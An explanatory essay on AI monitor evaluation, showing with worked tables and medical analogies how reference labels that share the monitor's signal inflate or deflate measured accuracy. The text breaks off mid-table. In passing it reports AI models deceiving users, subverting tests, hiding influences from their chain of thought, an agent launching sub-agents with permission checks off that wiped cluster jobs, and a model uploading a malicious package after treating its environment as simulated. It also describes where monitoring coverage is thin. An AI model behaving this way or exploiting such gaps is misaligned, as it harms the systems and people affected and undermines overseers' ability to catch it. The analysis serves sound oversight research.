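# When the ground truth for an AI monitor is built from the monitor's own signal

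## What AI monitors are and how their accuracy is measured

An AI monitor is a system that scores or flags an AI model's outputs for a particular fault, such as a false statement or an attempt to deceive the user or cheat on a task. Researchers measure a monitor's accuracy by comparing its flags with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct for the same outputs. The procedure that produces these labels is called the reference standard, a term from medicine. The comparison measures how often the monitor is right if the labels are independent of it, but often they are not, and the researchers are then partly comparing the monitor with itself.

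For example, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used a monitor to decide which of a language model's responses were deceptive. The monitor, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-Nano, received the question, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), the final answer and, where the dataset had one, a reference for the correct or honest response. To check its labels, they gave 600 of the responses to three other models with the identical prompt. Two agreed with the monitor on 81.7% and 80.2% of the responses, and the third on 69.5%. Majority labels from human annotators also matched the monitor fairly well. But Asad and colleagues warn that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", because nobody has a ground-truth deception label for these responses. All four models judged the same text, so if a chain of thought leaves out the real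 reason for an answer, all four may label the response honest, which raises the agreement rate.

Chain-of-thought monitors can miss most cases of influence, at least on some tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) determined the right verdicts without reading the chains of thought. They asked seven models to choose between two options, then repeated the task with an irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as a passing remark that one airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices. When a model switched its choice, the detail had influenced it, random variation aside. Five monitor set-ups, which combined three models and three prompts, then searched the chains of thought for that influence. Individually, they found it in 4% to 23% of the switches. At least one of the five found it in only 27%, so the set-ups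 largely missed the same cases.

A human reader missed them too. Across four tasks of this kind, the reader labelled 60 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and the main monitor had missed the influence in 40 of them. In 39 of those 40 the human found no influence either. Anyone using the human's verdicts as reference labels would have scored 39 misses as correct. (The problem varies a great deal by task. When the models were choosing a software library for a coding job, the same monitor caught 93% of the switches.)

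### Kinds of monitor and the usual source of their labels

Uncertainty scores rest on the idea that a model is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure. The simplest ones use the probability that the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed, measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. They sample ten answers to the same question and put two answers in one cluster if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if p_k is the share of answers in cluster k, the score is

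H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, an eight-to-two split scores 0.50, and ten different meanings score 2.30. The method suits arbitrary errors, where the model answers correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. It does not help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Labels for uncertainty scores mostly come from question sets with known answers, but researchers still need a way to decide whether a free-form answer matches the known one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods they use: word overlap, similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, or a model judge, meaning a language model that produces the reference labels. For the first two, researchers must also choose a threshold above which an answer counts as correct, and published thresholds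 for one common overlap measure range from 0.1 to 1.0. Model judges are now a standard choice. For example, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors using labels from GPT-4o-mini, which is given the reference answers.

Activation probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe needs labels for both training and testing, so flawed labels can affect both. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning about security flaws contained a given step, such as tracing the flow of data. They produced the labels by applying fixed rules to the reasoning text, and they recorded the activations while the model processed that same text. The probes scored between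 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers reasonably conclude that the probes recover what the text contains, which is a weaker finding than showing that the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

Researchers can also derive the labels from activations and check whether readers of the text agree. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), three model judges received the chain of thought with some summary signals and sorted each case into one of five categories. Each pair of judges agreed on 77% to 82% of cases, but their majority verdict matched the activation-based label only 24% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the judges labelled whole cases, while the activation analysis worked step by step. It isn't obvious which set of labels is closer to the truth.

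Chain-of-thought monitors look for signs of a fault in the model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. The researchers note that a property such as "was the model influenced by X?" is hard to label without an oracle, so they use constructed cases, whose design settles the label in advance without anyone having to inspect the output. One method is to change the input and see whether behaviour changes, as in the airline example. Another uses mathematics problems that a model can solve only through one of a few known theorems. A third uses coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so a model whose code passes the tests must have subverted them.

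Labels for chain-of-thought monitors in everyday use are harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that the company's monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI validated the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations but did not describe how it had labelled them.

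Prompted language models are general-purpose models with instructions to look for a fault. Most chain-of-thought monitors are of this kind, but a prompted model can also examine only code or actions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests prompted monitors both on bare yes-or-no answers and on verdicts that must include quoted evidence. Reference labels for the faults they look for often come from another prompted model. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark for deception in software work, a model judge reads the request, the model's stated reasoning and its response, then labels the response as honest, deceptive or a failure of ability. The researchers compared three candidate judges with human annotations before choosing one. A monitor tested against these labels shares evidence with the judge if it reads the same reasoning.

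Giving a judge the correct answer does not guarantee good labels either. Li, Ma and colleagues also gave a jury of three models the reference answer and had it assess analyses of vulnerable code. Of 34 analyses that human reviewers rated incorrect, the jury rated only 4 incorrect. The task is hard for people too, since two human reviewers with the same inputs agreed only moderately.

### Measuring accuracy

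Suppose a model produces 10,000 transcripts and misbehaves in 200 of them. A monitor flags 120 of the 200 and also flags 490 of the 9,800 benign transcripts. Since the true status of every transcript is known, the results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Misbehaving | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

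The standard measures are ratios of these numbers:

- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are bad: 200/10,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags: 120/200, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of good outputs that it does not flag: 9,310/9,800, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flags that are right: 120/610, or 19.7%.

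So four flags in five are false alarms, even though the monitor is right about 95% of benign transcripts. There are simply far more benign transcripts to be wrong about. Writing p for prevalence,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same monitor would have a positive predictive value of 92.3% if half the transcripts in a test set were bad, but only 2.3% if 0.2% were bad. OpenAI estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% for its deception monitor, but the precision carries over to real traffic only if deception is about as common there as in the internal dataset.

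Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. The monitor gets 94.3% of transcripts right, but one that never flags anything would get 98%. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use the measure for this reason. The share of unflagged transcripts that are benign can mislead in a similar way. It is 99.1% here, even though the unflagged transcripts include 40% of the misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues avoid the dependence on prevalence by multiplying sensitivity by specificity, which gives 0.57 for the example and 0.25 for a monitor that flags at random half the time.

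Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers usually report their accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random bad output gets a higher risk score than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, meaning a wrong answer scored higher than a right one about 79% of the time. For a monitor that gives only flags, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity if ties count as half, which gives 0.775 for the 10,000 transcripts. Like those two measures, AUROC does not change with prevalence alone, so a monitor can have a respectable AUROC even when most of its flags are wrong.

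### Five ways the labels can mislead

The columns of the table give true status. Outside constructed cases researchers rarely know this, and they fill in the columns from reference labels instead. The example's true values (60%, 95% and 19.7%) stay the same whatever labels somebody uses, but the values that a study reports may be quite different. Five faults can cause this:

- Incorporation bias: the monitor's result, or the signal it reads, helps to decide the reference label.
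- Partial verification: only some outputs get a reference label, and the monitor's result affects which ones.
- Differential verification: flagged and unflagged outputs get their labels from different procedures.
- Reference error: the reference label is wrong about some outputs.
- Spectrum bias: the test cases are easier or harder than those the monitor meets in use.

Medical researchers studied all five of these problems first. In their studies, the test under evaluation, called the index test, corresponds to the monitor, and the patient's disease corresponds to the fault. Kohn and colleagues describe all five in their 2013 guide for emergency physicians, where they call reference error "imperfect gold standard bias". STARD, a reporting checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, dates from 2003. Its current version includes an item on whether the people who decided the reference standard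 had access to the index test's results. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain each item in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*.

A heart study that Kohn and colleagues discuss shows why that item is there. Two cardiologists decided which patients had acute heart failure. The researchers let them see the chest X-rays but not the result of the blood test that was the study's main subject. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to Kohn and colleagues, this shows only that the cardiologists relied heavily on heart size when making the diagnosis. Labels for a chain-of-thought monitor have the same weakness when a reviewer decides them by reading the chain of thought.

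## How labels that share the monitor's signal inflate accuracy

The cardiologists in the heart study based their diagnoses partly on the X-ray and partly on other evidence. The earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain misbehaviour, can show how much this partial reliance distorts reported accuracy. The monitor's true sensitivity is 60%, its specificity 95% and its positive predictive value 19.7%. Suppose nobody knows which transcripts contain misbehaviour, so a human reviewer supplies the reference labels. The reviewer catches 70% of the misbehaviour and clears 99% of the benign transcripts, both higher rates than the monitor's.

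### A blind reviewer with independent errors

Suppose the reviewer never sees the monitor's verdicts, and the errors of the two are independent. This means that, among misbehaving transcripts, the reviewer is just as likely to catch the ones that the monitor flagged as the ones it missed, and similarly for false alarms among benign transcripts. Of the 120 misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags, the reviewer labels 70%, or 84, as bad. Of the 490 benign ones that it flags, the reviewer labels 1%, or 4.9, as bad. The same sums for the unflagged transcripts complete the table. (The entries are expected counts, hence the decimals.)

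| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 88.9 | 521.1 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 149.1 | 9,240.9 | 9,390 |
| Total | 238 | 9,762 | 10,000 |

Apparent sensitivity is 88.9/238, or 37.4%, while true sensitivity is 60%. Apparent specificity is 94.7% and apparent predictive value is 14.6%, both slightly below their true values. So a study with a good reviewer and proper blinding makes the monitor look much worse than it is.

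Apparent sensitivity falls because the reviewer wrongly labels 98 benign transcripts as bad. The monitor flags only 5% of these, and the other 95% count as misses by the monitor. The misbehaviour that the reviewer overlooks doesn't contribute to the fall, because the monitor flags 60% of the 140 cases the reviewer finds, the same rate as for all 200. If the reviewer caught every case of misbehaviour but still labelled 1% of benign transcripts as bad, apparent sensitivity would be 41.9%. It would be exactly 60% if the reviewer missed 30% of the misbehaviour but never raised a false alarm.

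Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the general formula. In words, with independent errors,

apparent sensitivity − true sensitivity = −(share of "bad" labels that are wrong) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where the sensitivity and specificity on the right are the monitor's true values. Here the difference is −(98/238) × 0.55, or −22.6 percentage points. The formula for specificity has the same form but uses the share of "good" labels that are wrong, which is only 60/9,762, so specificity hardly moves. When misbehaviour is rare, a reviewer needs extremely high specificity before the "bad" labels are mostly right.

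### When the monitor's verdict enters the label

A team might treat every flag as a confirmed case and add whatever else the reviewer finds. A transcript then counts as bad if the monitor or the reviewer says so:

| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 610 | 0 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 149.1 | 9,240.9 | 9,390 |
| Total | 759.1 | 9,240.9 | 10,000 |

Apparent sensitivity rises to 80.4%. Specificity and predictive value are both 100%, as they would be for any monitor, because no flagged transcript can be labelled good. Of the 759 transcripts labelled bad, about 583 are benign.

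Medicine has examples of this rule. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that reported how accurately troponin T, a blood protein that signals heart muscle damage, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T. In the study's defence, they point out that it was mainly about a different blood test. Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in medical research, gives the example of prostate-specific antigen, a blood test for prostate cancer. Some studies of its accuracy used the test result as one of the criteria for deciding who had the cancer.

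The opposite rule counts a transcript as bad only if the monitor and the reviewer both say so:

| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 88.9 | 521.1 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 9,390 | 9,390 |
| Total | 88.9 | 9,911.1 | 10,000 |

Now sensitivity is 100% by definition and specificity is 94.7%. The monitor appears to miss nothing, but the labels leave out 116 of the 200 cases of misbehaviour, including all 80 it failed to flag. Predictive value is still 14.6%, as with the blind reviewer, because the labels of flagged transcripts have not changed. A team that reviews only flagged transcripts and assumes the rest are benign would get the same table.

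Combining verdicts can still give a nearly correct sensitivity if the monitor's own verdict is left out. Subtil and colleagues also analyse "and" and "or" rules that combine two reference tests and exclude the test under evaluation. If a transcript is labelled bad only when two blind reviewers of the same quality both call it bad, and their errors are independent of each other and of the monitor's, they will wrongly agree on about one of the 9,800 benign transcripts. The monitor's apparent sensitivity is then 59.5%, very close to the truth, even though the pair find fewer than half the cases. The same "and" rule gave 100% when the monitor's verdict was one of the two.

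Outright rules like these are fairly easy to spot in a paper's methods section. It is harder to notice a reviewer who sees the flags and sometimes goes along with them. Suppose the reviewer copies the monitor's verdict on a random 30% of transcripts and judges the other 70% independently:

| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 245.2 | 364.8 | 610 |
| Not flagged | 104.4 | 9,285.6 | 9,390 |
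| Total | 349.6 | 9,650.4 | 10,000 |

Apparent sensitivity is 70.1%, specificity 96.2% and predictive value 40.2%. Predictive value is the most inflated, at about double the true 19.7%. Of the 245 flags that the labels seem to confirm, 150 are on benign transcripts. The monitor also looks better partly because copying has made the reviewer's labels less accurate. They now correctly identify 67% of the misbehaviour instead of 70%, and 97.8% of benign transcripts instead of 99%.

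The inflation is even larger for a useless monitor, such as one that flags 5% of transcripts at random. Its true sensitivity is 5% and its true predictive value is 2%. If the same reviewer copies 30% of its verdicts, these appear to be 50% and 32%.

The cardiologists' use of the chest X-ray was probably similar, although nobody knows how often it decided the diagnosis. Kohn and colleagues find the same fault in studies that judge emergency heart ultrasound against the treating doctor's final diagnosis, which the ultrasound had surely influenced. They argue that such a study measures how well the test predicts the diagnosis, so it reveals more about doctors than about the test. Likewise, a monitor study whose reviewers saw the flags partly measures how well the monitor predicts the reviewers' judgments.

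The effect of copying depends on how much of it there is:

| Verdicts copied | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 37.4% | 94.7% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 23.1% |
| 18% | 59.9% | 95.6% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 70.1% | 96.2% | 40.2% |
| 50% | 82.4% | 97.3% | 57.3% |
| True value | 60% | 95% | 19.7% |

At 18%, the apparent sensitivity is almost exactly right, but only because the reviewer's false alarms lower it about as much as the copying raises it. The apparent predictive value is already far too high.

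A poor result from contaminated labels is not always an upper limit on a monitor's accuracy. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had undoubtedly looked at the scans. The scans still did rather poorly. Worster and Carpenter conclude that they are probably even worse in reality, and that incorporation bias really matters only when a study reports excellent accuracy. Kohn and colleagues reason the same way about this study. The inference works if the surgeons made few errors of their own. But at 10% copying, the monitor's apparent sensitivity is 51.2%, which is higher than it would be with an independent reviewer but still lower than the true sensitivity.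 Catalog of Bias correctly notes that incorporation can lower estimates as well as raise them.

### Shared errors without copying

Blinding the reviewer prevents copying, but it does not make the reviewer's errors independent of the monitor's, because the same features of a transcript can mislead both. Incriminating wording is a likely example when both read the chain of thought.

Suppose that 120 of the 200 misbehaving transcripts contain such wording, for example an explicit plan to cheat, and the other 80 do not. Also suppose that 500 of the benign transcripts sound guilty, perhaps because the model considers cheating and decides against it. The reviewer is blind again, and the errors are independent within each of the four groups.

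| Transcripts | Number | Monitor flags | Reviewer labels bad | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misbehaving, incriminating wording | 120 | 108 | 114 | 102.6 |
| Misbehaving, no such wording | 80 | 12 | 26 | 3.9 |
| Benign, guilty-sounding | 500 | 400 | 90 | 72.0 |
| Benign, nothing suspicious | 9,300 | 90 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 610 | 238 | 178.6 |

Overall, the monitor still has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and the reviewer still has 70% and 99%. But apparent sensitivity is now 75.0% (178.6/238), up from 37.4% with independent errors, and apparent predictive value is 29.3%. This happens without the reviewer copying the monitor, and a check of the reviewer's overall accuracy would find no change.

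Subtil and colleagues' algebra separates the two effects. Reference error lowers the estimate by 22.6 points, as before. Dependence raises it by the number of transcripts with both a flag and a "bad" label beyond what independence predicts, divided by the total number of "bad" labels. This is (178.6 − 88.9)/238, or 37.7 points, so the net overstatement is 15 points. About three quarters of the increase comes from benign transcripts that the monitor flags and the reference labels "bad", which shows that shared false alarms can matter more than shared misses when the fault is rare.

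Kohn and colleagues consider correlated errors usual in medicine. Patients with mild or early disease are more likely to test negative on both the index test and the reference, while patients with a similar-looking condition are more likely to test positive on both.

Kohn and colleagues use whooping cough, or pertussis, as their example. The traditional reference standard is bacterial culture, which rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Baughman, Thompson and colleagues (2008), in *Utility of Composite Reference Standards and Latent Class Analysis*, note that this low sensitivity has hampered numerous evaluations of newer tests. In the study Kohn and colleagues use, researchers tested 212 patients with a bad cough using culture, an antibody test and PCR, which detects the bacteria's DNA. They concluded that 27 had pertussis. PCR was positive in 10 of the 27, a sensitivity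 of 37%. Culture was positive in 8 of the 27, and PCR was positive in 5 of those 8. With culture as the reference standard, PCR's measured sensitivity would have been 62.5%.

If the two tests' errors had been independent, PCR would have found about 3 of the 8. It found 5, presumably because both tests need enough bacteria in the sample. The other 5 patients with positive PCR results would have counted as false alarms, lowering apparent specificity to 97.5%, even though the researchers assumed that PCR gives no false positives. Using a single reference standard therefore raised apparent sensitivity and lowered apparent specificity. The true sensitivity may be below 37%, because the 27 exclude any patients whom all three tests missed.

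The size of the effect is easiest to see when the reference standard never gives false positives, because independent errors then leave sensitivity unbiased. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes such an example, constructed so that the reference finds half of all cases and the index test's true sensitivity is 80%. The index test's apparent sensitivity is also 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but it rises to 96% if the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients.

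Monitors and their labels can easily share errors. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's blind human reader, for example, read the same chains of thought as the monitor and missed nearly all the same influences. Giving the monitor and the labeler different evidence should help. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which trains models to reason in ways a monitor can follow, the monitor reads the reasoning without the final answer. The verifier, which determines what the model actually did, reads the final answer without the reasoning or the monitor's verdict. However, the same Qwen model fills both roles. It may misinterpret a task in both, and the agreement would then look like a correct detection.

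Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make some of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.391, which by a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Part of the overlap comes from a shared tendency to report contradictions that aren't there, which accounted for just over half of the unanimous errors.

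Even a different kind of system can share the monitor's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised grading models and finds that the two kinds tend to be wrong in the same places. It lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the grading scheme, similar training and a reluctance to award top marks, but the data could not separate them.

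### The effect on AUROC

In an appendix, Santilli and colleagues work out the consequences for monitors that give scores. They study hallucination detection, where the labels are "correct" and "incorrect". Let A be the true AUROC, p the share of "correct" labels that are right (no longer the prevalence), and q the share of "incorrect" labels that are right.

To compute an apparent AUROC, a researcher in effect draws one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, and checks whether the second has the higher score. Since either label may be wrong, there are four possible pairs. If the label errors are independent of the score, given the true status, the chances are as follows:

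| Answer labelled "correct" is really | Answer labelled "incorrect" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the second scores higher |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | Incorrect | pq | A |
| Correct | Correct | p(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | (1 − p)q | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | Correct | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − A |

Two answers of the same true status are a coin toss, and when both labels are wrong the comparison runs backwards. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up and simplifying gives

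apparent AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

If a monitor's true AUROC is 0.79, and 95% of the "correct" labels and 85% of the "incorrect" labels are right, the factor p + q − 1 is 0.80. The monitor's margin over chance then shrinks from 0.29 to 0.232, which gives an apparent AUROC of 0.732. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved the same identity earlier, in different notation, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015).

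Strictly speaking, the AUROC estimate in this situation is biased towards 0.5, as Santilli and colleagues say in their appendix, although their main text calls it "unbiased". The monitors still rank in the same order if p + q is greater than 1. But every monitor's lead over chance shrinks by the same factor, and so does the gap between any two monitors, which makes real differences harder to detect in a small test set.

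The shrinkage can be severe when the fault is rare. With the blind, independent reviewer from the 10,000-transcript example, 99.4% of "good" labels are right but only 58.8% of "bad" ones are. The shrinkage factor is 0.58, which lowers the monitor's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.660.

This effect is easy to underestimate if you look at the reviewer's error rate instead of the error rate among the labels. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for random label flips in which the factor is 1 minus twice the flip probability. This matches the identity above only when good and bad outputs are equally common. In that case, flipping 1% of labels at random lowers the apparent AUROC from 0.775 to 0.770. With 2% misbehaviour, the same flip rate makes a third of the "bad" labels wrong and lowers the apparent AUROC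 to 0.684.

Dependent errors break the derivation because the last column of the table no longer holds. Suppose that confident but wrong answers are especially likely to be labelled "correct", and uncertain but right answers "incorrect". Then, when two answers have the same true status, the chance that the one labelled incorrect has the higher risk score rises above one half, and the monitor gets credit for predicting the labeller's mistake. All four chances go up, so the apparent AUROC does too, and it can exceed the true value.

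Neither the monitor nor the labelling method normally has access to the other's results, so any correlation must come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as one possible cause, because rare words can raise a model's uncertainty and also make a right answer look wrong by reducing its word overlap with the reference. Another possible cause is using one model for both jobs. The cause they confirmed in their experiments is answer length.

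A small example shows how answer length can cause monitors to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers, and half of each group are long. A monitor that scores long answers as riskier has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling method is right about 90% of answers, and its errors depend on length. It marks a fifth of the long correct answers as incorrect and a fifth of the short incorrect answers as correct.

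| | Labelled incorrect | Labelled correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long | 220 | 280 | 500 |
| Short | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The length monitor now has an apparent sensitivity of 64.7% and specificity of 57.6%, which average to an AUROC of 0.611. A genuine monitor with a true AUROC of 0.64, whose scores are unrelated to length, is subject only to the ordinary shrinkage, which multiplies its margin above 0.5 by 0.75. Its apparent AUROC is therefore 0.605, lower than that of the worthless length monitor.

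Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much an uncertainty measure's ranking can improve when the labelling method is chosen to favour it. They counted how often each of 14 measures ranked in the top three across question-answering tests, first with labels averaged over several model judges and then with the labelling method that suited the measure best. Semantic entropy ranked in the top three on 12.5% of tests with the averaged labels and 33% with its most favourable labels. A measure based on the model's least likely word rose from 12.5% to 50%, and even answer length rose from 31% to 56%.

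Comparisons between monitors are safest when each monitor's errors correlate with the labels' errors to a similar degree. In a simulation of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests could be fairly accurate even with an imperfect reference. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. A chain-of-thought monitor and an activation probe differ in this way if the labels come from someone reading the chain of thought.

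### Which way the bias goes

Label errors that are independent of the monitor's errors usually lower its apparent accuracy, while errors the two share usually raise it. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a review of how to evaluate classifiers, makes much the same point and adds that errors often can't be assumed to be independent when the classifier and the reference are based on the same phenomenon.

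Label errors that the monitor shares raise its measured accuracy, and label errors that it doesn't share lower it, so the net direction depends on the balance between the two. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that positive dependence does not guarantee overestimation. In their example, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors are moderately dependent. The test's estimated sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity.

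With a correlation of 0.3, the test in that example has an apparent sensitivity of 57% at 10% prevalence and 85% at 90% prevalence. At 10% prevalence, most of the "bad" labels are false alarms by the reference. The test repeats more of these errors than it would by chance, but still fewer than half, which lowers its apparent sensitivity.

The correlations measured between model judges are large enough to matter here. Suppose the errors of the monitor and the blind reviewer in the 10,000-transcript example are equally correlated among misbehaving and benign transcripts. With no correlation, apparent sensitivity is 37.4%. At 0.21, the average in Hossain and colleagues' study, it is 60.1%, almost exactly the true value, because the shared errors happen to offset the reviewer's false alarms. That average comes from judges on other tasks, so this is only an illustration. At 0.39, the average in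 *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, apparent sensitivity is 79.6%. The reviewer catches 70% of the misbehaviour and clears 99% of the benign transcripts in all three cases, so the reviewer's accuracy alone is not enough to predict which sensitivity a study will report.

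## What happens when mainly flagged outputs are checked

The reviewer in the 10,000-transcript example has so far labelled every transcript, which few teams that run a monitor can do. The 610 flagged transcripts contain 120 cases of misbehaviour, or about one in five. The 9,390 unflagged transcripts contain 80 cases, or about one in 117. It is therefore sensible for a reviewer who wants to catch misbehaviour to focus on flagged transcripts, but that reviewer will learn almost nothing about how much the monitor misses.

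### How Anthropic reviews its flags

Anthropic described an arrangement of this kind in 2026. Its February risk report on its own models covers offline monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and does not block anything. By the end of August, the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

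*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's commentary on the company's second risk report, describes monitors that cover very different shares of traffic. One covers all outputs with extended reasoning from common agent set-ups, but not the prompts. Another covers both prompts and outputs, for 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic, and about 0.02% of the rest. An automated second stage filters out false positives, and researchers then read about 50 agent runs a week.

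From those 50 runs, the researchers can work out how often the two stages together are right when they raise an alarm, but not how often either stage misses something. Suppose a second stage sends 100 of the 610 flags in the running example to human reviewers, and 80 of them are real. The reviewers would see a precision of 80%, far better than the monitor's own 19.7%. But the whole system would catch only 40% of the misbehaviour, because the second stage threw away 40 real cases and the monitor never flagged another 80. The reviewers would see none of those missed cases.

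Having the monitor read a random 0.2% of traffic does not bias an accuracy estimate, because its verdicts don't affect which requests it reads. But it can't catch misbehavior in requests it doesn't read, so with a sensitivity of 60%, it would flag only about 0.12% of the misbehaving requests in that traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in that traffic.

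People have mostly learned of the misses in other ways. In one case described on ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use fell outside the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them wiped out many jobs on the cluster. Nobody had noticed the sub-agents before the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Such a test can prove that misses are possible, but it can't measure how common they are.

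A search for past incidents can miss cases, just as a monitor can. Anthropic's assessment covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth case came to light only when staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that this filter selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

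This is somewhat reassuring, but the second stage never examined the other 472 million transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it designed the wider search.

Known incidents are more useful for testing a monitor that had no part in finding them. Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors, when run on the incidents, missed the one the company considers most worrying, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor treated the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning. Reviewing flagged outputs would not have revealed this miss, and reading the transcript might not have either. Anthropic's first account, in July, largely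 accepted the model's statements that it was in a simulation, and the company now says it relied on them too heavily.

A clean result means little when people check only flagged outputs, as another case shows. For nearly a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors used its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting responsible also switched off the logging of flags. Anthropic later ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over the saved conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in those 62. It also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations, which makes a complete miss less likely.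 But checking the 62 transcripts can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

### Weighting a sample of unflagged outputs

To estimate the misses, someone has to read unflagged outputs. Suppose the team reviews all 610 flagged transcripts and a random tenth (939) of the 9,390 unflagged ones. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, so that partial verification is the only fault, the reviewer will find 8 of the 80 missed cases on average.

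| | Misbehaving | Benign | Reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
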